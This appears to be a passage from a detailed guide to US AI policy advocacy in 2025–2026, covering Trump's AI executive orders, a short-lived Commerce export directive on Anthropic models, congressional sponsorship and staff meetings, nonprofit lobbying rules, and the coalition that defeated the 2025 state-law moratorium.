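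The third tool is federal regulators. Trump's order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". It used the mandatory word "shall", whereas Biden's order had mostly encouraged independent agencies to act.

Three steps were due on March 11, 2026: the list, a notice about the broadband funds and the FTC's statement. Agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of them by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The late list also delayed the broadband penalty, which depended on it, and the communications commission's deadline, which started only when the list came out. On July 1, sixteen weeks after its statement was due, the FTC only requested comments on a proposed version. The White House published the order's recommendations for legislation in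 March, although they had no deadline.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one, Broadband Breakfast reported. The order may have contributed to this change, but Colorado legislators had already postponed the law in 2025 amid objections from business. Elsewhere the order seems to have deterred few legislators. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

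### The order that stalled over a phone call

In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews of new models could turn into a licensing system and help China catch up.

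The drafters had anticipated this objection and wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing. But a disclaimer couldn't remove the worry that a later government would make the system compulsory. The draft also had practical drawbacks. It would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the draft, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, so reviews could easily overlap.

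Others pushed Trump the opposite way. Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign the order, and days before the ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

Trump signed the order, now numbered 14409, on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. BGR, a lobbying firm, found two notable differences in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies had to consult. Sacks's call therefore delayed the order by less than two weeks, and the opponents probably won the shorter access period.

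Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access to it. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. Just Security pointed out that the order's 30-day wait comes before release to these partners, rather than before public release, which is how some press reports described it. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

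The order also provides no new money. It gives OMB 30 days to find out whether existing grant programs have funds for developing AI tools that detect software flaws.

### The Fable 5 directive

Ten days after Trump signed Order 14409, the Commerce Department issued a directive requiring a license before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order's disclaimer about licensing did not prevent this, because it covered only the order's section on frontier models. Another paragraph preserved whatever authority agencies already had by law.

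The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export license. Officials have regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters require no public comment period and can take effect immediately. This one arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

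The letter rested on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examined both grounds. The models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. But three of the department's own advisory opinions had treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and a bill pending in Congress would grant the power the department claimed in the letter. The military intelligence rule also covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter applied to all foreign nationals.

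Anthropic objected to the process as well as the result. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described only a narrow way around the model's safeguards. The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Two weeks after the first letter, the department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The directive had lasted 18 days. Its withdrawal probably left the court little to decide, and the department could try the same approach again.

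The episode may also have made voluntary cooperation look better to other companies. On June 26, another developer announced that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, although the process under Order 14409 was not due to be ready until August.

### An accord and a task force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He predicted that the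 companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

These promises overlap with the FRONTIER Act's audits and safety frameworks, but the accord has no regulator to set minimum standards or seek fines. It may still have some legal force, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The FTC could much more easily prove that a company never hired an auditor than that its controls were not "robust".

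The accord raised the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time". Supporters of legislation can cite that line and argue that the companies have already accepted the basic duties. Opponents can reply that Congress should first see whether the accord works.

Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", in a social media post on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members, including the chairman of the FTC, also hold senior federal jobs, so they already have staff and legal powers. But Trump did not say what powers the group itself would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

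*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. Trump said the task force would consult public interest groups, religious organizations and AI companies, among others. An outside group that wants an order in 2027 should therefore contact the task force before the assessment is finished, and preferably propose a specific instruction for a specific agency.

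### How long the measures last

The table shows what had happened to these measures by early December 2026. It also includes a Biden export rule and the one AI statute on Steptoe's list that had been enacted by August.

| Measure | Type | Legal force on companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (Oct. 2023) | Executive order | Reporting duty under the Defense Production Act | Trump revoked it after less than 15 months |
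| AI diffusion rule (Jan. 2025) | Export regulation | Licenses for exporting advanced chips and some model weights | Commerce announced its repeal in May 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (May 2025) | Statute | Criminal penalties and a duty to remove images | In force until Congress repeals it |
| Order 14365 (Dec. 2025) | Executive order | None directly; targets state laws | In force; agencies missed key deadlines |
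| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Executive order | None; developers may decline to take part | In force |
| Fable 5 directive (June 2026) | Agency letter | License requirement for one company's models | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |
| Frontier accord (Sept. 2026) | Voluntary agreement | No penalties of its own | In effect |

The Fable 5 directive had the most legal force of these measures but was the shortest-lived, partly because it imposed large costs on a company and its customers at once. A regulation can also end quickly, as the diffusion rule did. An agency normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and explain its reasons, but export controls are exempt from most of those requirements.

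Supporters can make an order more likely to last by getting agencies to turn it into regulations, long-term contracts and permanent jobs before the president leaves office. They can also ask Congress to write the useful parts into law, which is easier once an agency has shown that they work. Both take time, and an order that Trump signed in early 2027 would have only about two years before a new president could revoke it.

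## Winning sponsors and working with congressional staff

A member of Congress who likes a proposal may still be the wrong person to introduce it, because the sponsor has to get a committee chair to take up the bill, recruit colleagues and often reintroduce the bill in a later Congress. Outside groups therefore look at a member's committees, party, seniority and interest in the subject before asking them to sponsor a bill.

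A seat on the right committee may help most, because a member who has one can offer amendments at markup and bargain with the chair over other bills. Obernolte and Trahan both belong to the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that covers commerce, but neither has a leadership role on the committee, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC*. Of the four members who joined them, only Erin Houchin and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, serve on the committee.

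Colleagues also listen to members who know the subject. Obernolte's background as a computer scientist and game developer may have helped him become policy chair of the House Republican conference, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*.

Expertise doesn't guarantee influence with party leaders. In February 2026 four senior tech industry representatives told Politico that House Republican leaders had largely kept Obernolte out of their talks on AI. The article, *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI* (2026), also reported that the leaders had let his AI task force lapse. Obernolte's spokesman disputed that they had sidelined him, and the industry representatives had a reason to complain because they wanted the deal he was working on. Still, a group whose best-informed supporter has little influence with the leadership should look for a second sponsor who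 has more.

The sponsor also has to stay in Congress. The Center for AI Policy thought Senator Romney's retirement had drawn attention away from his 2024 bill. Anyone choosing a sponsor in December 2026 should ask which committees the member expects to join in January, because both chambers will reassign seats when control changes.

Many advocates want two lead sponsors, one from each party. Each sponsor can reassure colleagues who distrust the other, which helps a bill reach 60 votes in the Senate or two-thirds in the House under suspension of the rules. Whichever party wins the next election, one of the two will still belong to the majority.

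Such pairs have become harder to form. In June 2026, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent of the Republicans, at most 17 people, were critical. These labels are rough. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices heard how NOTUS had classified them. A member who is enthusiastic about AI may also support some regulation, as Obernolte does, so it is worth asking aides before ruling a member out.

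### Obernolte's search for a Democrat

Obernolte needed a Democrat willing to let federal law override some state AI laws, and he had better contacts among Democrats than most Republicans did. He hosts a monthly dinner club for members of both parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Obernolte* (2026). In 2024 he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the AI task force, which had twelve members from each party.

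Representative Ted Lieu was the obvious partner for Obernolte. In April 2026 the two introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package based on the task force's work. But Lieu balked at preemption, Obernolte's main demand, as Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) reported in *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*. Lieu was also helping to lead a commission that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had convened to write the party's own AI framework. If he expected Democrats to win the House in November, he had little reason to concede preemption in the spring.

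Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, was more eager for a deal. He held his own talks with Obernolte but then withdrew his support. Another Politico article, *The Democrat who thinks she can land an AI deal with Republicans* (2026), quotes Liccardo describing Obernolte as open-minded but limited by "constraints on his side of the aisle."

Trahan's talks with Obernolte became public shortly after Liccardo pulled out. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to Bullock. She told Politico that if a disaster came, she did not want to tell people that Democrats had been "waiting until we had the gavels".

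The talks were risky for her. She was hoping for a higher post in the House Democratic leadership, and a senior colleague complained anonymously that she was undermining the party's position. Within hours of the news, leading Democrats in the Massachusetts legislature wrote to warn her against a deal that would stop them from regulating AI, according to *House talks look at blocking some state AI laws* (2026). Advocates and Massachusetts voters soon started a petition against such a deal.

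The same article described two points that Obernolte and Trahan had not settled. Obernolte favored light or even voluntary vetting of AI developers, while Trahan wanted mandatory duties. They were also discussing a preemption clause that would expire after two years. The June draft had mandatory duties and a three-year clause, so Trahan seems to have won on vetting, and Obernolte probably gained from the longer preemption.

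Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that the negotiations had not started with preemption and that she would accept it "only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard". Other negotiators could take the same approach and settle the federal duties first, so that the member giving up state authority can see what they would get in return.

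The partnership produced a bill but did not win over either party's leaders. Lieu and the other co-chairs of the Democratic commission said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On June 16 more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the draft's preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The four members who joined Obernolte and Trahan on the July bill had all backed the June draft, so the bill was introduced with no new backers after seven weeks of revision.

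Axios also predicted that if Democrats won the House, as they now have, their own framework would probably replace the Obernolte–Trahan deal as the main vehicle for legislation. Groups that spent 2026 working with Trahan and Obernolte should get to know the commission's members and staff as well. Republicans willing to negotiate will remain valuable, especially in the Senate.

### A Senate aide's search for a Republican

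Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, joined the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, in 2023 on a science fellowship to advise on AI. Wagstaff drew up ideas for bills, and Kelly chose among them. One would have had the Commerce Department run a public campaign on what AI can and cannot do.

The office then looked for a Republican to co-lead the bill, ideally one on the Senate Commerce Committee. Wagstaff (2025) lists the replies in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*: one office objected that Kelly was not on Commerce, another was busy with a different AI topic, a third asked whether the bill could cost nothing, and a fourth might cosponsor it but did not want to lead. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, finally agreed. The two senators introduced the bill in July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff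 came to Washington.

The bill expired when that Congress ended. In May 2025 Kelly and Rounds joined Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz, who both sit on the Commerce Committee, in a new bill that merged their two earlier ones. It appropriated no money and dropped the national strategy that Kelly's bill had required. Two months later the committee still had not acted on it.

Wagstaff saw the process from the inside and had no organization to raise money for, which makes the account more useful than most. But it covers only one office and one bill, and Wagstaff did not say how many offices refused. Because the bill was meant to educate consumers, it also threatened almost nobody. A bill that regulates AI companies would probably meet more refusals, so an outside group should bring the sponsor a list of possible partners and know which parts of the bill it could drop to win a partner.

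### A half-hour with an aide

The right person to ask for is usually the legislative assistant who covers technology or, at a committee, the counsel who handles AI. It is also worth asking whether the office has a science fellow, since a fellow can start a bill despite having little formal rank, as Wagstaff's experience shows.

Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had almost no policy experience before going to Washington in May 2023. Wasil sent technology aides a short mass email that introduced the Center in a line or two and mentioned its forthcoming comments to a federal agency. The email led to 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in two months, according to *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between hath and Wasil, who appears as Orpheus.

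Wasil usually began by asking whether the aide had questions about AI. Most preferred to hear from Wasil first, so he briefly introduced the Center and its concerns, then paused. Some aides asked about extinction, while others wanted to discuss deepfakes or how to regulate AI without losing to China. In the best meetings, aides described what their own office was working on.

Many of them asked for draft legislation, which Wasil had not brought. A group that has a model bill should bring a short version. Wasil also regretted writing agency comments of more than 20 pages. Halfway through the trip, he began handing out a printed page summarizing the Center and its proposals. Wagstaff likewise recommends a one-page brief, delivered in person if possible.

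That page should name the bill and state exactly what the office should do, such as cosponsor it or ask the chair for a markup. It should also state and answer the strongest objection, because the aide will probably hear it from someone else.

Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a separate group from Wasil's, wrote that one of the most common questions in its meetings was "What does group X think about your policy?" Most offices want to support bills that can pass, and a bill's chances depend partly on who is for and against it. An advocate should therefore talk to likely opponents before going to Congress. Telling an aide honestly that a trade association opposes section 4 but could accept a longer deadline is more useful than claiming that everyone supports the bill.

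After the meeting, Wasil sent everyone the finished comments and wrote personal notes to the most interested aides. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, a post by a local advocate, recommends getting the aide's contact details and sending regular news about AI. When an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the advocate had already met a legislator's staff and could quickly send them good coverage of the incident.

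Advocates disagree about how frank to be. Green-Lowe reported in 2025 that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research brought "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting, while proposing mandatory audits led to further invitations. Wasil had mentioned loss of control only as one item on a longer list of dangers and later wished to have emphasized it more. PauseAI volunteers asked congressional staff in 2026 to support a treaty halting frontier AI development. One thought the meetings had gone fairly well but found them hard to judge, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. Green-Lowe's advice may be out of date now that members of Congress have introduced a ban. Asking for something the office could do this year is still sensible.

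### What the advocates' numbers can show

Wasil noted that aides are polite to visitors, so a pleasant meeting is weak evidence of influence. Wasil therefore looked for signs of interest that took more effort. A few aides shared work their offices were drafting or introduced Wasil to colleagues, and Wasil met two members of Congress. About 10 percent of the offices were considering leading on AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted about four aides who cared a great deal about extinction risk and could help advance a bill, or roughly one for every 15 meetings.

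Even that rate may be too high for Congress as a whole, because Wasil met only aides who had answered an email about AI. The trip also took place in the months after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, when many aides had not yet formed a view. The account is good evidence that a newcomer could get meetings in 2023, but it does not show that the meetings changed any bill.

The Center for AI Policy had met more than 50 congressional aides while it was still drafting its model bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. By May 2025, less than two years after its launch, it had held 406 congressional meetings and 20 events, including expert panels and happy hours. At one event in February 2025, teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks to congressional staff, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half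 an hour.

Green-Lowe wrote that the Center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in under two years averages a little over 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members. The claim can be true only if about a tenth of offices had someone seriously responsible for AI, which matches Wasil's 2023 estimate.

The three sets of edits that offices accepted are better evidence of the Center's influence than the number of meetings. Several offices also invited the Center to propose AI safety measures for the annual defense and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. Congress had not yet acted on these proposals when Green-Lowe wrote, so the invitations show only that offices were willing to listen. All these figures come from Green-Lowe's funding appeal. The Center's public endorsements are easier to check, because its website listed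 seven bills whose sponsors had published its support, including one by Obernolte.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has published lessons from briefing more than 140 lawmakers. *Cheat Sheet*, a volunteer's guide to congressional meetings, recommends them. The group began its briefings with members of the British Parliament, so the total does not measure its reach in Congress. It also does not show whether lawmakers went on to cosponsor or change a bill, which would be more informative.

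### What nonprofits may do

A nonprofit's type under section 501(c) of the federal tax code affects how much it can lobby and who will fund it. The table compares the two most common types among AI policy groups.

| Activity | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare group |
|---|---|---|
| Offering donors a tax deduction | Yes | No |
| Teaching aides about AI risk without taking a position on legislation | No limit | No limit |
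| Urging an office to support a bill | Limited | No limit if it serves the group's mission |
| Urging the White House to issue an executive order | Generally not lobbying under the tax rules | No limit if it serves the group's mission |
| Supporting or opposing candidates | Forbidden | Allowed if it is not the group's main activity |
| Taking money from private foundations | Yes, but not earmarked for lobbying | Only for charitable work other than lobbying, with extra oversight |

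A charity that asks an aide to back its model bill is lobbying, even if no member has introduced the text. Answering a committee's written request for technical advice generally does not count as lobbying.

By default, a charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its work, but that standard is vague. Most charities can instead file a short form and follow a spending formula. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its mission in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million. A charity with the same budget as the Center for AI Policy, $1.6 million, could spend about $230,000 on lobbying. At most a quarter of that could go toward urging the public to contact Congress.

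The Center chose 501(c)(4) status so it could lobby freely. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress, including Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who later wrote to AI companies' chief executives about their safety commitments. Some organizations run both a charity and a 501(c)(4), with separate accounts, and the Center was trying to set up its own charity in 2025.

A different law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, governs registration as a lobbyist. A group with its own staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and has at least one paid employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over a three-month period. Time spent preparing for meetings counts toward the 20 percent. Once registered, the group files quarterly reports that list its lobbyists, issues and spending.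 Unpaid volunteers don't have to register, but employees who press senior White House officials for an executive order may have to, even though the tax rules generally don't treat that as lobbying.

### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

The Center started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. By January 2025 it had a staff of ten. Its lobbying team included former aides to members of both parties, but only two lobbyists covered all of Congress. Green-Lowe argued that the lobbyists also needed support from policy experts, organizers and a communications director, because congressional offices asked whom the Center represented and whom it had consulted. More than 90 percent of the Center's budget went to salaries and health insurance, so it could not save much without letting people go.

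In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after half-hour video calls, and Green-Lowe hired staff expecting such donations to continue. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half, and eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest donors to AI safety work. By May the Center had about $150,000, roughly one month's spending, and it shut down later that year.

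Green-Lowe wrote that none of the funders offered specific criticisms. Some had found better uses for their money or no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety. Others had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding. One reader, who worked in government relations, suggested that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their donors had made such grants riskier. Another suspected that donors with investments in AI companies were reluctant to slow those companies down, but was not sure this explained the Center's trouble. With only Green-Lowe's side of these conversations, it is hard to rule out the simplest explanation, that funders thought other groups were doing the job better.

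Green-Lowe argued more broadly that people worried about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research. Congress was alarmed about AI in the spring of 2023, he said, but the AI safety movement had neither a concrete bill nor a network of advocates to promote one. Disasters can make unlikely laws possible, as the September 11 attacks did for the PATRIOT Act, and lawmakers will then turn to people they already know. Even small advocacy tasks were not getting done. The Center was the only group listed as endorsing a 2024 bill that would have spent $5 million on ways to check who was ordering synthetic DNA. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying that year, fifteen times the Center's annual budget.

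A funder could answer that research produces more predictable results. Green-Lowe acknowledged that a donor who pays for a paper can expect it within months, while Congress may do nothing for years, however skilled the advocates are. Advocacy also depends on research, since aides want draft text and answers to technical questions. And a funder learns little about a group's effectiveness from the number of meetings it holds.

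Events in 2026 supported part of Green-Lowe's argument. The Mythos model gave Trahan a reason to negotiate, and outside groups that had text and comments ready influenced the bill. But Obernolte and Trahan wrote it after the Center had closed, so these events support paying for advocacy before a crisis more strongly than they support the claim that the Center itself had to survive.

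## Building a coalition across interest groups

A coalition is a set of organizations that press for the same measure while keeping their own staffs and agendas. It gives an advocacy group an answer when congressional aides ask who else supports its proposal. It also gives a small group things it lacks, such as members in a senator's home state or a spokesperson Republicans trust. In return, the group gives up some control over what it asks for.

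Opponents of AI regulation build coalitions for the same reasons. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, leads the industry campaign for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### What each bloc wants

| Bloc | Usual priorities | What could drive it out of a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Testing, audits and incident reports for the most powerful models | A deal that protects children and artists but blocks state laws on frontier models |
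| Child-safety and family groups | Limits on chatbots, and a right to sue | A frontier bill that overrides state chatbot laws |
| Unions | Jobs, and a say in how employers use AI | A bill that offers workers nothing |
| Consumer and civil-rights groups | Protection from fraud, discrimination and misuse of personal data | Preemption of state consumer laws |
| Creators | Control over their work, voices and likenesses | Legal protection for companies that copy them |
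| State officials | Freedom to pass and enforce their own laws | Almost any federal ceiling |
| National security conservatives | Keeping advanced chips and models away from China | Rules that seem likely to slow American companies |
| Religious and populist conservatives | Curbs on large technology companies; protection of children and human dignity | Partners or language they associate with the left |

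These blocs overlap. Actors belong to a union and also want control over their likenesses, and many state officials care about AI mainly because of children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counselor, objected to the federal moratorium because it threatened a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so she would have had to wait until 2027 to respond, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

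Members of the same bloc also disagree with each other, as religious conservatives do about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place that no machine should take. Joe Allen, who has worked on Steve Bannon's podcast, called building such a machine one of the most "blasphemous endeavors" imaginable. But a group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI to advance faster, as long as it did so responsibly, and an organizer who assumes that all churches want a pause will lose these ministers' support.

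National security conservatives can be allies on some provisions and opponents on others. In mid-2025 Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, proposed tracking the location of advanced chips and keeping model weights under American control. AI safety groups want much the same measures. But the concern about China behind these proposals also leads other conservatives to oppose almost any rule that might delay a new model.

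### Putting the coalition together

Organizers should begin by listing who gains and who loses from each provision, because they will miss possible allies if they consider only the bill as a whole. In a frontier AI bill, a preemption clause helps developers and takes authority from state officials. Whistleblower protection helps employees, so it might interest a union that has no view on computing thresholds. Mandatory audits create work for auditors, so an auditing organization's praise for them may partly reflect self-interest.

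The list helps organizers find a demand that every member can sign. Any senator can claim to have met a vague demand such as "AI should be safe", but each clause added to make it more specific gives somebody a reason to drop out. A useful test is whether an aide could read a bill and say whether it complies. "Congress must not override stronger state laws" passes, and members can still disagree about what the state laws should require.

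Before anyone negotiates, coalition members should agree on what none of them will trade away. A lawmaker who wants to break up the coalition can offer one bloc an exemption, and that bloc may have only hours to decide. It helps if members promise not to endorse a compromise until the others have had a chance to check the text.

Members then divide the work by what each does well. Lawyers can analyze new wording overnight, membership groups can get their members to make phone calls, and groups with Washington staff can take the analysis to the right offices. One organization should keep the list of signers and get each one's approval in writing, since a group that finds its name on a letter it didn't approve may leave the coalition.

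The last decision is who speaks to whom. A Republican governor can tell a Republican senator that a provision is bad for the party, which few AI researchers could do convincingly. Some partners may also work better apart. Spitfire News described an event held by Humans First, an AI advocacy group, at which three organizers with backgrounds in left-wing activism addressed an audience that seemed mostly liberal. Allen, another organizer, who voted for Trump, sat in a back corner and did not speak. Allen would be more useful on a conservative podcast than the organizers who spoke.

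### The 2025 moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. The House passed a ten-year version in May 2025 as part of the budget bill, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Few people had noticed it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she would have voted no if she had known the moratorium was in it.

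Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules, which they thought would help China catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, also backed the moratorium.

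Putting the ban in the budget bill was attractive because the bill went through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

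The rewrite also gave opponents a new argument. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that the bill added $500 million for AI, but advocates warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the entire $42 billion broadband program. That warning could matter to governors who had no opinion about AI but cared a great deal about rural internet service.

By late June, opponents of the AI moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organizations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*. Unions, faith groups and more than 100 consumer and children's organizations also objected. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote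 that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

The governors' letter was especially well designed because it let a Republican senator vote against the moratorium without seeming to vote against President Trump. In it, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors praised Trump's budget bill and his plans for American dominance in AI, then objected to this one provision. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took care to present the opposition as bipartisan. On June 18 she held an online discussion with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the attorneys general of both their states.

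On Sunday, June 29, Cruz almost broke the coalition by making a deal with Blackburn. The deal would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. The exemption for artists was meant to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars AI imitations of a performer's voice without consent. Blackburn also thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

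A state law would lose the exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A company could argue that almost any child-safety law did so. LawAI analyzed the text on Sunday night, and advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

Conservatives were pressuring Blackburn at the same time. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Davis went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty", and both men reportedly called Blackburn's office. Davis also told reporters that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral (Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)).

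Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, as IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported. On Monday night she joined Cantwell in backing an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99–1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because senators had no reason to defend the provision once it was clearly going to lose. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, noted that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Republicans held 53 seats, so opponents needed four Republicans if every Democrat voted to remove it. Cruz said his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck with it. That is doubtful because Republicans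 Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Susan Collins had also opposed the moratorium in some form, though the compromise might have won back one or two of them.

It is also hard to tell which part of the campaign changed Blackburn's mind. Davis is the main source for claims about his own influence, and advocacy groups have an incentive to overstate theirs. LawAI's analysis and the calls probably worked together. The analysis gave Blackburn a respectable reason to reverse herself, since the text did not do what she wanted, and the calls made it politically risky for her not to.

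### The second attempt

In November 2025 Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led an effort to put preemption in the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Trump called publicly for "one Federal Standard".

The defense bill gave Democrats more influence than they had in the summer, because it needs 60 votes in the Senate and House leaders often need Democratic votes when some Republicans oppose it. A supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House Democrats, voted to oppose any preemption language in the bill. They cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes and suicides among teenagers who had used chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that several Republican lawmakers and governors also objected.

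On December 2 Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill, which he said "wasn't the best place" for it. He told reporters that leaders had to "build a separate coalition" for that bill, PYMNTS reported. Sponsors of any controversial rider face this problem because the people assembling votes for a must-pass bill do not want to lose some of them over an unrelated subject. The final text of more than 3,000 pages left preemption out, according to MeriTalk.

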